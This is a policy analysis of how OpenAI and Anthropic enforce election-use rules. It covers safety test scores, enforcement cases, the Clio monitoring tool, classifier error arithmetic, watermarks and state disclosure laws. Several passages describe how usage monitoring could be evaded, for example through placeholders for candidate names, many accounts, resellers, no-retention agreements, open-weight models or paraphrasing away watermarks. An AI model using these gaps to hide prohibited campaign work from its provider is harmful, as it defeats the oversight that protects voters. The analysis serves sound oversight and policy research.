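All three tests used ChatGPT itself, whereas a texting vendor would normally reach a model through the API and write its own instructions. The persuasion experiments provide some incidental evidence about models used that way, since the chatbots in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study almost never refused to argue for a policy. Arguing about a policy doesn't necessarily break OpenAI's rule, but a vendor that wanted a persuasive chatbot would have little reason to expect the model to refuse just because the argument was political.

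### What Anthropic's scores measure

In April 2026, Anthropic published results from its own election tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were then two of its newest models.

| Test | What earns a good score | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 single requests about elections | Refusing the 300 harmful ones and helping with the 300 legitimate ones | 100% | 99.8% |
| Simulated influence operations | Responding appropriately as a user works through a manipulation campaign step by step | 94% | 90% |
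| Political evenhandedness | Treating opposing views with equal depth and care | 95% | 96% |

The first test is much more useful because it includes legitimate requests. A model that refused everything would score only 50%, as would one that never refused. Sonnet's 99.8% implies about one wrong response in 600. Opus made no mistakes, and if the 300 harmful requests were a random sample of those Claude receives, its true failure rate on such requests would probably be below 1%. But Anthropic chose the requests itself, based on how people talk to Claude about elections, and people trying to misuse the model may ask in ways Anthropic didn't think of.

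The influence operation test is harder because each step can look innocent. Someone might ask for a description of a retired nurse in Ohio, then for the nurse's opinions on a Senate race, then for 40 comments in the nurse's voice. Sonnet failed 10% of the time and Opus 6%. In normal use, Anthropic adds monitoring and its own system prompt, which should catch some of what the model misses. The system prompt would help less with a vendor's product, since the vendor writes its own.

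Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and carry out an influence operation on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Opus 4.7 and the more advanced Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. These two models' refusals are therefore more meaningful than those of a model that couldn't have done the work.

This evidence is of little use for judging whether a ban on ordinary campaign writing is enforced, because the 600-request test treats such writing as legitimate. To pass Anthropic's test, Claude should fulfill a request for ten fundraising emails for a Senate candidate, even though OpenAI's policy requires ChatGPT to refuse it. Claude could therefore get a perfect score even if it wrote every email that OpenAI forbids.

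Deceptive requests often contain evidence of the deception, such as a false election date or an instruction to write fake testimonials. But a request for a campaign email looks the same whether the email will go to one person or to a million, so a model that is very good at detecting deception could still be unable to detect large-scale use.

The scores don't cover all the rules Anthropic had in April 2026. Its policy still prohibited using personal data to target voters, but Anthropic left this rule out of its summary of the election rules in the same announcement. It also published no separate score for requests to tailor a message to someone's voter file. Anthropic dropped the rule in November without having published evidence of how well it had worked.

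OpenAI's 2026 election statement gives no comparable score for its ban on scaled messaging. OpenAI could quickly run a useful test that pairs forbidden requests, such as texts for three groups of voters, with permitted ones, such as a speech on the same subject. The test would repeat each request many times, in ChatGPT and through the API.

Outside tests suggest that providers haven't controlled deception either, at least with images. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026, with a follow-up in October. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves, and in October some would still create fake election images.

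By October 20, OpenAI was answering requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that viewers would be less likely to mistake the images for evidence. This kind of safeguard doesn't require a refusal, but it has no obvious equivalent for a fundraising email, which is equally useful to a campaign in any style.

### Actions against campaigns and their vendors

The earliest known case mostly concerns how a company advertised its use of ChatGPT. In spring 2023, the Washington data company FiscalNote said in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to boost productivity in "the multi-billion dollar lobbying and advocacy industry." After OpenAI intervened, FiscalNote removed the passage and added a note that ChatGPT could be used only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns." It told Semafor that it had never intended to break the rules and had deleted the text for clarity.

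The dispute was about the description of two connected products. VoterVoice helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. SmartCheck, which OpenAI didn't object to, uses ChatGPT to advise advocacy groups on subject lines, links and other features of their emails. Semafor reported that OpenAI got a press release changed, but not that FiscalNote's customers had to do anything differently.

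In January 2024, OpenAI barred the start-up Delphi from its platform, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, which relays a Washington Post report. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated Representative Dean Phillips, for a super PAC supporting his presidential campaign. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model.

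OpenAI's action against the vendor is the clearest example of a provider shutting down a campaign chatbot. The penalty was limited, since the super PAC could still look for another model. Switching would be easier for a campaign today because open models have improved a great deal since then. The bot also impersonated a real politician, which makes it an easier case than an assistant that answers questions about a candidate in its own voice, like the one Defend Our Courts used in Wisconsin.

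FiscalNote had issued a press release, and Dean.Bot was a public chatbot named after a presidential candidate. OpenAI could have learned of either from the news, so neither case is evidence that it can detect a consultant who privately uses ChatGPT to write emails.

The only total for enforcement actions comes from Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), which reports about 100 election-related actions worldwide that year, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, account bans. A small proportion of the election-related Claude.ai conversations that Anthropic analyzed broke its policy, mostly through political campaigning, so it did detect ordinary campaign use. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the actions were bans or whether any involved a professional campaign.

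There seems to be no public report of OpenAI or Anthropic penalizing a US campaign or texting vendor in 2026. OpenAI warns that it can restrict accounts or impose other penalties for violations of its campaign rules, and it reports that its detection has improved since 2024. Its election statement doesn't give the number of penalties or describe any involving a campaign.

OpenAI set up an Election Operations Center for the midterms, which was to stay active until officials had counted all the votes. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) quotes Josh Lawson, who leads OpenAI's work on civic risk, telling Politico that the center would help "enforce our policies as people head to the polls." His examples were about deceptive images and reliable voting information. The center opened days before the election, so it could do little about messages that campaigns had been sending since spring.

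Some campaigns discussed their chatbots openly, as Ace Parsi did with CBS News in late October. If Parsi's vendor used an OpenAI model, the service was publicly breaking OpenAI's rules. Outsiders don't know which models the vendors use, so they can't tell whether the absence of penalties means that OpenAI's ban was working or that nobody was enforcing it.

### More effort against covert operations

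OpenAI discloses much more about covert influence operations, and has published regular reports on them since February 2024. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of banned accounts that probably originated in China. That summer, OpenAI also investigated accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as members. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

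Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, according to a report in October. Ahmed recounts that they tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI caught the operation.

The case closest to domestic campaigning is from the Philippines. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts linked to a marketing firm there, which had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short social media comments about national politics. The firm was working on its own country's politics, much as a US consultant would. But OpenAI treated the work as a covert influence operation, so the case doesn't show how it would treat a firm that put its client's name on the messages.

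These investigations show that OpenAI can connect accounts, look into who is behind them and publish what it finds. It is also sensible to give fake journalists priority over a county commissioner's newsletter. As a result, though, the published record covers enforcement of the rules against deception fairly well but hardly covers enforcement of the ban on campaigning. Google's published record is even more limited. In the company's recent bulletin on influence operations, Bernard found no mention of anyone using its generative AI products.

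OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Harris and three other politicians in the month before the 2024 election. This shows that the image filter was active, but the requests were all for images, so they didn't test the rule on campaign writing. Most of them may also have been jokes, and the figure leaves out the requests that got through.

### Few cases and an unknown number of violations

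Anthropic took 100 enforcement actions in 2024, but the share of violators it caught depends on how many users broke the rules. Assuming each action was against a different user, it caught half of them if there were 200 and 0.5% if there were 20,000.

Anthropic reported that elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude's use over most of 2024. If people had 100 million conversations with Claude that year, 0.5% were about elections, and one in 100 of those broke the policy, there would have been 5,000 violations, or 50 for every enforcement action. The total number of conversations and the violation rate are guesses, and one warning may cover many conversations by the same person. Still, 100 actions worldwide is very few given that Anthropic's ban covered all political advocacy for most of that year, even by ordinary residents. Part of the explanation may be that few political consultants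 used Claude then.

AAPC's two surveys of consultants suggest that OpenAI has more violations to find. In them, 20 to 26% of respondents named writing emails, texts or fundraising appeals as AI's most valuable use, which would be 43 to 55 of the 213 people in the 2026 survey. If three-quarters of them used ChatGPT, like the sample as a whole, then 30 to 40 were probably doing what OpenAI forbids. Some may have been writing for corporate clients, but the estimate also leaves out consultants who write campaign emails with ChatGPT and named a different use as the most valuable. By comparison, there have been only two known actions against US political firms since 2023.

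OpenAI may have taken many more actions privately. A consultant who loses an account has a good reason not to complain publicly, because that would mean admitting to clients and reporters that the firm broke the rules. Anthropic's 100 actions were also unknown to the public until the company published the total.

OpenAI could have penalized a handful of US political firms in 2026 without the public hearing about it, but probably not dozens. This assumes that each penalized firm had a 10% chance of becoming publicly known, in which case 20 penalties would all stay secret about 12% of the time, and 50 would do so about 0.5% of the time. The 10% is a guess, and a quiet warning is less likely to become news than a ban.

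A ban can also work without many penalties if people obey it for fear of punishment. Some campaigns surely do comply, and surveys of AI use can't measure how many emails consultants wrote by hand to avoid breaking the rules. But the two congressional candidates who reported using their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising did so in public filings, which anyone at OpenAI could search for the company's name. They probably either didn't know about the ban or didn't expect OpenAI to enforce it, since candidates who feared losing their accounts would hardly have put that in writing.

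## What a provider's own monitoring can detect

How much a provider could detect with more effort depends on how the campaign uses the model. A chatbot that talks with thousands of voters through the provider's own API is easy to find. A staffer who writes fundraising emails in ChatGPT looks much like anyone else writing emails, and a provider can't see any use of an open-weight model that a vendor runs itself.

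### Signals of campaign use

The content of the requests is the most obvious signal. A classifier can score each request for how likely it is to break a policy and flag those that score above a threshold. A request for a text asking suburban mothers to donate to a Senate candidate should score high, but so might a student's request for a mock campaign speech or a resident's request for a letter to a newspaper. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent requests.

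Volume and repetition can reveal automated services. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations and writes five replies in each, its vendor sends the provider 50,000 requests. An online shop's customer service bot may send just as many, so high volume is suspicious only when the content is political. A vendor could spread its requests over many accounts, but the requests would still resemble one another.

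A chatbot's standing instructions are probably the strongest signal of campaign use. The vendor normally sends the candidate's name, biography and positions with every request so that the chatbot can answer on the candidate's behalf. The vendor could write "Candidate A" and have its own software fill in the name afterwards, but the biography and the voters' questions would still identify the candidate.

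Connections to texting or email tools are easier to hide. OpenAI forbids users from connecting campaign messages to outside distribution tools. If the model itself operates such a tool, OpenAI can see the tool's description and each command to send a message. But if the model only writes the reply and the vendor's own software sends it, OpenAI sees just the text.

Account details and payments can identify some campaigns. OpenAI could look for customers who pay with a campaign committee's card or register with its email address, and compare their names with public filings. OpenAI would then know which accounts to examine, but not which ones broke the rules, because campaigns may use ChatGPT for memos and research. The search would also miss consultants, who pay in their own firms' names, and volunteers with personal subscriptions.

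### What investigators can add

OpenAI and Anthropic also employ people to investigate misuse, and these investigators can use evidence from outside the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), its investigation of the International Burke Institute started with AI-generated social media posts, which led investigators to the institute's website and to the operators' efforts to hide that they were in Russia.

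The same approach would work well on a campaign chatbot, since anyone who receives its texts can talk to it. An investigator could text the chatbot a sentence that nobody else is likely to write, then search the provider's recent requests for it. A match would identify the account behind the chatbot. If the search found nothing, the vendor might be using another company's model or buying the provider's model through a reseller that keeps the text.

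Investigations take skilled people's time, so providers reserve them for serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of work on threats such as cyberattacks, surveillance and weapons.

### How Clio finds patterns

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic built to find such patterns without having people read millions of chats. It works in four steps:

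1. A language model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description for it.
4. The software sorts the groups into broader categories, which analysts can browse and search.

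In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so providers can afford to use it widely.

For general research, Clio discards groups that come from too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's results, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group. Such a rule would discard a group of twenty campaign emails. But Anthropic turns this protection off for safety work, and a few authorized staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

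Clio can detect coordination even when each conversation looks harmless. In one case, it found many accounts asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, found that the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. A consultant who used many accounts to write a large volume of campaign emails could leave a similar pattern.

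In the months before the 2024 US election, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then used Clio to group them. Staff reviewed the groups and looked more closely at suspicious ones, sometimes reading conversations and removing accounts. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't reliably identify what a user intends, detect rare behavior or prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic doesn't automatically penalize accounts based on how Clio groups conversations.

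### How common election conversations are

Anthropic has published several estimates of how much of Claude's use concerns elections:

| Period and users | Politics in general | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, all products | not given | under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 US vote, all products | not given | just over 1% |
| One week before mid-October 2026, US Claude.ai users | 5.75% | 0.51% |
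| Election Day 2026, US Claude.ai users | about 10% | over 5% |

The first two figures come from Anthropic's 2024 election review, which used Clio. The others come from the company's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The increase from 2024 to 2026 may be partly because Anthropic changed which users and products it counted.

The number of conversations a provider would have to check also depends on how it defines politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations, compared with Anthropic's 5.75%. Anthropic's figure includes public policy and social issues, which probably explains much of the gap. A provider using this broad definition would have about ten times as many conversations to check as one that looked only at elections.

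Violations of Anthropic's election rules were far rarer, appearing in about five of 250,000 conversations sampled from the autumn of 2026 (about 0.002%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of this to more than twice as high. Among election conversations alone, the violation rate was about one in 255.

OpenAI probably has a much higher rate of violations, because its rules also forbid ordinary campaign emails. The sample also came from Anthropic's consumer app, which texting vendors wouldn't normally use.

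### Why half the alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose people have 10,000 conversations about elections, and 200 of them break the provider's policy. A classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations. The result is

true alarms = 0.95 × 200 = 190

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,800 = 196.

Slightly more than half of the 386 alarms are false, although the classifier is right about nearly 98% of all the conversations. The proportion depends heavily on how common violations are:

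| Violations per 10,000 election conversations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (Anthropic's autumn 2026 rate) | 37 | 199 | 16% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

Anthropic's actual classifiers have been less accurate on some subjects. Tamkin and colleagues compared the classifiers' flags with ratings by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also missed violations, flagging only 31% of conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes and often overlooking translations of sexually explicit text. These results are from 2024 and don't concern elections, but a classifier for campaign material could have similar trouble with, for example, a fundraising text in Spanish.

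A provider could have people review each alarm before penalizing anyone. Reviewing the 386 alarms at five minutes each would take about 32 hours. If the reviewers judged 95% of cases correctly, the provider would penalize about 180 violators and 10 innocent users.

If 30% of the penalized violators and 80% of the wrongly penalized users appealed, the provider would get about 62 appeals, mostly from people who had broken the rules. At 15 minutes each, the appeals would take another 16 hours. With labor at $50 an hour, review and appeals together would cost about $2,400, or $13 per violator penalized. A million election conversations would keep about 120 people busy for a week.

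A large provider could afford this, but its mistakes could hurt campaigns. If a campaign wrongly lost its account on October 30 and won an appeal ten days later, it would get the account back too late to help in the election. The workload would also peak when there was least time to correct mistakes. The share of US Claude conversations about elections was about ten times as large on Election Day as in the earlier sample week, and most of those users just wanted information.

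Waiting for several alarms from the same account would reduce false accusations. An innocent user with 20 election conversations would have less than a 1% chance of setting off three or more alarms if the classifier's errors were independent. But classifiers tend to make the same mistake on similar conversations. A teacher who assigns mock campaign speeches might set off an alarm every time, as a Dungeons & Dragons player would have with Anthropic's older classifiers.

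### Which uses stand out

OpenAI forbids most of the uses in this table, but some are harder to detect than others. The ratings assume that the campaign or its vendor uses the provider's own service and lets the provider keep the text.

| Use | What the provider can see | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot holding 10,000 conversations with voters | The same instructions about a candidate in every request | Easy |
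| A separate message for each person in a voter file | Thousands of similar requests containing ages, parties or addresses | Easy |
| Hundreds of versions of an ad | A burst of requests about the same candidate | Fairly easy |
| Twenty emails tailored to groups of voters | A few requests a week, mixed with other work | Hard |
| One email sent to 50,000 people | One request | Very hard |
| A speech that a staffer later pastes into an email | One permitted request | Practically impossible |

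A large campaign chatbot is relatively easy to detect because its vendor has to give the model information about the candidate to make it useful. It also runs for weeks, so a classifier that missed 90% of its requests would still flag thousands. OpenAI therefore has no good technical excuse for failing to find one that uses its API directly.

Twenty emails are much harder to find. If a staffer writes one each weekday, the emails are spread over four weeks and make up a small part of the account's activity. The treasurer of a parent-teacher association uses ChatGPT in much the same way.

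OpenAI can't always tell from a conversation whether it broke the rules, because OpenAI allows the same paragraph in a speech but not in a campaign email. The campaign chooses between them later, in its email software, where OpenAI can't see it. ChatGPT could ask what the paragraph is for, but a staffer who knew the rules would say it was for a speech.

It can also be unclear whether a campaign is using a model to decide who gets which message. OpenAI allows campaigns to analyze data for their operations but forbids using its tools to match messages to voters. A request to sort a spreadsheet of voters by age and past turnout could serve either purpose.

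The uses that matter most for persuasion are generally also the easiest to detect. In most of the experiments, chatbots changed opinions more than single messages did, and a campaign can't run thousands of conversations without leaving evidence that the provider can detect.

### Detecting deception instead of scale

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalized vote targeting. Anthropic can easily see that a customer is running a campaign chatbot, but it must now also work out whether the chatbot is honest.

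Anthropic can detect some kinds of dishonesty from the text alone, such as a vendor's instructions telling Claude to pose as a volunteer named Katie. A missing disclosure is harder to detect. Claude doesn't receive the campaign's first message to a voter unless the vendor includes it in the request, so Anthropic may not know whether that message mentioned the AI.

False claims about a candidate's record can also be hard to spot. A classifier may detect a wrong date for a presidential election, but it probably can't detect a false claim about how a county commissioner voted on a sewer bond in 2019. Anthropic would need the minutes of the meeting to check the vote.

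Anthropic's rule against hiding a message's sponsor has a similar weakness. A chatbot can truthfully identify itself as an assistant from "Neighbors for Better Schools" while a casino owner secretly pays for it. Evidence of the owner's funding would be in bank records rather than in the conversations.

### Where monitoring stops

Many campaigns use a provider's model through a vendor or reseller. A vendor's account may combine several candidates' chatbots with nonpolitical work, though the standing instructions should still distinguish them. With a reseller such as AWS or Microsoft, the provider may not get the text at all, but it may still have some information about how the model is used. Anthropic reported in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) that it was working with AWS and Google Cloud to detect election-related harm by customers using Claude on their platforms. Its 2024 usage figures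 also covered these services, so it had at least some overall information about them.

Agreements not to keep a customer's text create another gap, because the provider's investigators have nothing to read afterwards, even if a classifier checked each request. Anthropic runs Clio on only part of its direct API traffic for safety investigations, and excludes some trusted organizations that have such agreements. A provider could count how many of a customer's requests were flagged without storing the text. That would reveal a busy campaign chatbot, but nobody could check whether the flags were right.

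The published research leaves out business customers even more broadly. Tamkin and colleagues' results come from free and individual paid accounts, not from the team and large-company accounts that many consulting firms probably buy. A low rate of violations in the consumer app is therefore weak evidence of how often professional campaigners break the rules.

Privacy is a good reason for some of these limits. A campaign's conversations may contain its private polls, attacks on an opponent and donor lists. A provider that kept and studied all of this would know the plans of both sides in the same race. An employee could leak them, or a court could order the provider to hand them over. Tools such as Clio reduce how many conversations people have to read, but the provider still has to hold the text for the tool to analyze it.

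This monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models that a vendor runs on its own machines. The super PAC behind the Dean Phillips chatbot reportedly planned to switch to an open-weight model after OpenAI cut off its vendor. Researchers have since made even a small open model about as persuasive as a commercial model from 2024. Stricter monitoring could push the most determined vendors toward such models, where nobody would enforce the rules against deception either.

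### Verified customers and declared accounts

Providers already verify customers for some sensitive work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives verified people access to advanced models for defending computer systems. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals versions of Claude with fewer restrictions on biology. Both programs give people a reason to identify themselves, but a campaign has none under OpenAI's present rules, because verification would bring it closer scrutiny and no new permissions.

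A provider could instead offer declared political accounts. A campaign that registered its name and vendors could do things that undeclared users may not, such as write campaign emails or run a labeled chatbot. The provider could then treat a large undeclared campaign chatbot as a violation in itself, without arguing about whether its messages were deceptive or "scaled."

Declared accounts would also make classifiers more useful, because forbidden messages would be more common on them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 conversations on such accounts broke a remaining rule. A classifier that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would produce 285 true alarms and 70 false ones. About 80% of its alarms would be correct, even though its error rate on permitted conversations would be five times that in the earlier example.

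Registering campaigns with the provider would mainly burden small campaigns and the provider's staff. A congressional campaign can prove its identity with its federal registration, but a candidate for school board may have filed only a paper form with the county clerk. The provider would also hold a list of campaigns that use its product, which rivals and journalists would want to see. People who wanted to break the rules unnoticed would not register, so someone writing twenty emails on a personal account would be as hard to find as before.

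### Duties for vendors

A vendor sees more of a campaign's work than the provider does, so it can often check for violations better. OpenAI has begun to require some intermediaries to make such checks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that since November 20, services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval. These services must use safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and act on problems.

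These duties mostly don't apply to campaign vendors. They cover services such as model routers, which pass a customer's requests to one of several models, but not texting services, which build a model into their own product.

OpenAI could extend the approval rule to any vendor that sends bulk messages to the public. It could then detect a texting company before the company texted any voters, but the rule would also delay many harmless services, such as pharmacies' prescription reminders. A narrower contract might require only political vendors to name their clients, keep their conversations for a few months and show the provider the first message of each campaign. Such a contract would be most useful to Anthropic, which needs to know whether voters are told they are texting with an AI.

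A vendor also earns money from the campaigns it would have to report. Under OpenAI's ban, an honest campaign texting company would have to report all of its work. It could report to Anthropic without losing access under that provider's rules, and might welcome a way to show clients that it complies. Either provider would need to audit vendors occasionally, because a vendor could hand over only its most compliant conversations.

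### Sharing between providers

A vendor that loses its account with one provider can open one with another provider the same day. Providers could prevent this by sharing information, as they already do for serious threats. Anthropic reports that it shared intelligence from its investigations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. If one provider found a vendor using false identities to deceive voters, warning the others would take little effort and would probably be worthwhile.

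Sharing the names of ordinary campaigns is much harder to justify. Anthropic may allow a chatbot that OpenAI forbids, so a shared blacklist would extend the strictest company's rules to all the others. A false alarm would also do more damage, since a candidate could lose access to every leading model in the last week of a race. xAI has no clear election policy, according to Bernard, so it would have little basis for acting on such a warning.

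Resellers such as AWS and Microsoft could run a provider's classifier on their own systems and report only how many times it flagged each anonymous customer. They would pass on the text or the customer's name only after a reviewer had confirmed a serious violation. This could detect a large chatbot without giving the provider every customer's conversations. It would detect few email writers, for the same reasons that the provider's own monitoring misses them.

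## What outsiders can detect and what disclosure laws add

A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines leaves no record with any provider, but it still has to text voters and bill the campaign. Journalists, researchers and election officials can examine the texts and payments. From these they can often tell that a campaign used AI, but rarely which model, and they need to know the model to determine whether the campaign broke a provider's policy.

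### Campaign finance reports

Federal campaigns report to the FEC the recipient, date, amount and purpose of their payments. The Washington Post used these reports to find 39 candidates with OpenAI subscriptions, but the reports don't show what anyone wrote. Small purchases may not appear, because a candidate's committee has to itemize payments to a recipient only once they total more than $200 in an election cycle. A $20-a-month subscription could go unlisted for ten months.

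Payments to specialized vendors reveal more. A campaign that pays Convos, which sells AI texting, has almost certainly bought that service, but the report still wouldn't show which model the service uses.

Much of this information goes unreported when a consultant pays. The campaign might report $40,000 for "digital consulting," and federal rules generally don't require it to list what the consultant bought. A super PAC's direct payments to a texting vendor are public, but they appear in the super PAC's own reports, so someone who searched only the candidate's reports would miss them. Those payments may be the larger ones. The Dallas Express describes AI spending in Texas politics ranging from six-figure super PAC investments to software subscriptions under $200.

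### Advertisement libraries

Some online platforms publish libraries of the ads they have run, often with the sponsor and a spending range. Outsiders can use them to count versions of an ad. Three hundred near-identical ads in a week would be strong evidence of messaging at scale, though not of AI, since campaigns can also produce variants from templates. The libraries don't include emails, text messages or chatbot conversations.

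They are also incomplete when the platform fails to recognize an ad as political. Meta and Google stopped running political ads in the European Union in 2025, before new EU rules took effect. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* reports that in January 2026 the research organization Political Capital found 181 political ads on Facebook in Hungary, placed by 14 candidates from Fidesz, the ruling party at the time. Meta had classified and removed only 19 of them. The other 162 avoided explicit party branding.

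Researchers in Cyprus searched the ad libraries of Meta, Google and TikTok for the names of parliamentary candidates and parties. They too found election ads still on sale but couldn't get the data they needed from X, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU political ad rules leave elections open to foreign manipulation*.

Outsiders could measure how badly Meta enforced its ban because Meta publishes the ads it runs. No AI provider publishes a comparable record of what its models write for campaigns.

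### Texts forwarded by voters

For text messages, the closest substitute for an ad library is a collection of texts that voters forward to researchers or journalists. A complete thread can show what a chatbot told someone and whether it disclosed that it was an AI. Comparing texts forwarded by many voters could also reveal whether a candidate made conflicting promises to different groups.

A collection of messages that annoyed people enough to forward them can't show how common a practice is. Researchers could instead recruit a random panel of voters and ask them to forward every campaign message they get. If the panel had 2,000 members and a campaign texted 5% of the electorate, about 100 members would get the first message. But if only 1% of recipients held a real conversation, the panel would capture only about one conversation.

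Researchers would therefore have to reply to the texts themselves. They could ask the sender whether it was human, check its claims about the candidate, and repeat the same questions from several phones. A long, fluent answer within a second would be good evidence of a machine, but it wouldn't identify the model. Asking the chatbot which model it was wouldn't be conclusive either, because the vendor writes its instructions and could tell it how to answer.

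### Test requests

Anyone can send a model forbidden requests, as the Washington Post did with ChatGPT. Such tests show how a model responds to particular wording on a particular date, not whether any campaign uses it. Even if a model refused all 20 of a researcher's requests, it might still comply with up to 14% of similar ones. Showing with the same confidence that the compliance rate is below 1% takes about 300 refusals in a row. The researcher would also have to repeat the test through the API, and again after each update.

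### AI-text detectors and watermarks

Detectors are classifiers that estimate whether AI wrote a text. In 2023, OpenAI withdrew its detector, which had caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Commercial detectors have become much more accurate since, at least on longer passages.

Detectors suit research on campaigns fairly well, because AI-written campaign emails are probably common. Suppose AI wrote 3,000 of 10,000 emails, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 2,700 emails correctly and 70 wrongly, so about 97% of its flags would be correct. That is accurate enough to estimate how many emails AI writes, but a weak basis for accusing one campaign whose staffer edited a draft. Even a correct flag wouldn't establish a violation, because Claude is allowed to write fundraising emails, although ChatGPT is not.

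A watermark could identify the provider. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favors one half. Someone with the key can then count how many words come from the favored half, which in ordinary writing would be about half of them. Chance would produce 130 or more such words in fewer than one 200-word passage in 50,000. But the same proportion in a 20-word passage, 13 or more words, would come up by chance about 13% of the time. A single text message is therefore usually too short to test, though an investigator could combine many different messages from one sender.

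According to Bernard, Google applies its SynthID watermark to all its generative products, apparently including text. But its Gemini app checks only images, video and audio for the watermark, so a journalist can't use it to check a leaflet's text. Paraphrasing can also weaken a text watermark, and a vendor running an open-weight model can leave it out.

### State laws in the US

The disclosure statutes in North Dakota and California are much narrower than NPR described in July 2026. It reported that campaigns in those states have to tell recipients in their first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

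North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires a disclaimer on political content that uses AI "to visually or audibly impersonate a human." It exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text. An AI agent that only sends text messages doesn't impersonate anyone visually or audibly, so the requirement apparently doesn't apply to it, even if it poses as a volunteer. The bill doesn't specify an enforcer or set its own penalty.

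A second North Dakota law may matter more to a vendor whose chatbot invents facts. KVRR's *Gov. Armstrong signs 2 bills affecting North Dakota political communications, advertising* reports that House Bill 1204 extended the state's ban on false political ads to text messages, phone calls and social media posts. The ban covers falsehoods published knowingly or "with reckless disregard" for the truth. Violations are a misdemeanor, so prosecutors enforce it. It is unclear whether a chatbot's reply to one voter counts as publishing an ad.

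California's bot law, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, applies only if a bot's user intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. A chatbot that pretended to be human but told only the truth about its candidate would therefore arguably be legal. A user who discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

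The definition of a bot creates further gaps. Akin Gump's *California’s New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019) quotes it as "an automated online account" where all or substantially all of the actions are "not the result of a person." A phone number may not count as an online account, and the service might fall outside the definition if a staffer approved every reply. *Disclosure requirements*, an online compliance guide, says the state attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

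A California bill, AB 410, would have added a separate duty for anyone who uses a bot to communicate autonomously, but a committee stopped it in August 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

New Jersey is considering a bill, A4729, that fits campaign chatbots better. According to O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026), a chatbot that uses generative AI to tell voters about an election, or about a candidate's record, positions or qualifications, would have to disclose the AI before delivering the content. The rule would apply even without intent to deceive, and it would cover school board races. The bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee in May 2026, the latest action listed in LegiList's *A 4729* (2026). O'Toole Scrivo's summary does not identify who would enforce the rule.

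The bill's penalty is $6,000 for a first offense and $12,000 for each later one, so its strength depends on what counts as an offense. The fine for 10,000 undisclosed conversations would be 60 cents per conversation if they counted as a single offense, and about $120 million in total if each counted separately.

Most other state laws on AI in campaigns concern fake images and recordings. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reports that at least 29 states restrict AI in campaign ads. Most of these laws only require labels on ads that show candidates doing or saying things they never did or said. Many of the restrictions apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election.

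### AI voices in phone calls

The clearest federal restriction applies to phone calls. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a campaign generally needs a person's consent before using one to call their cell phone. The ruling covers conversational AI as well as recordings, but not text messages that AI writes.

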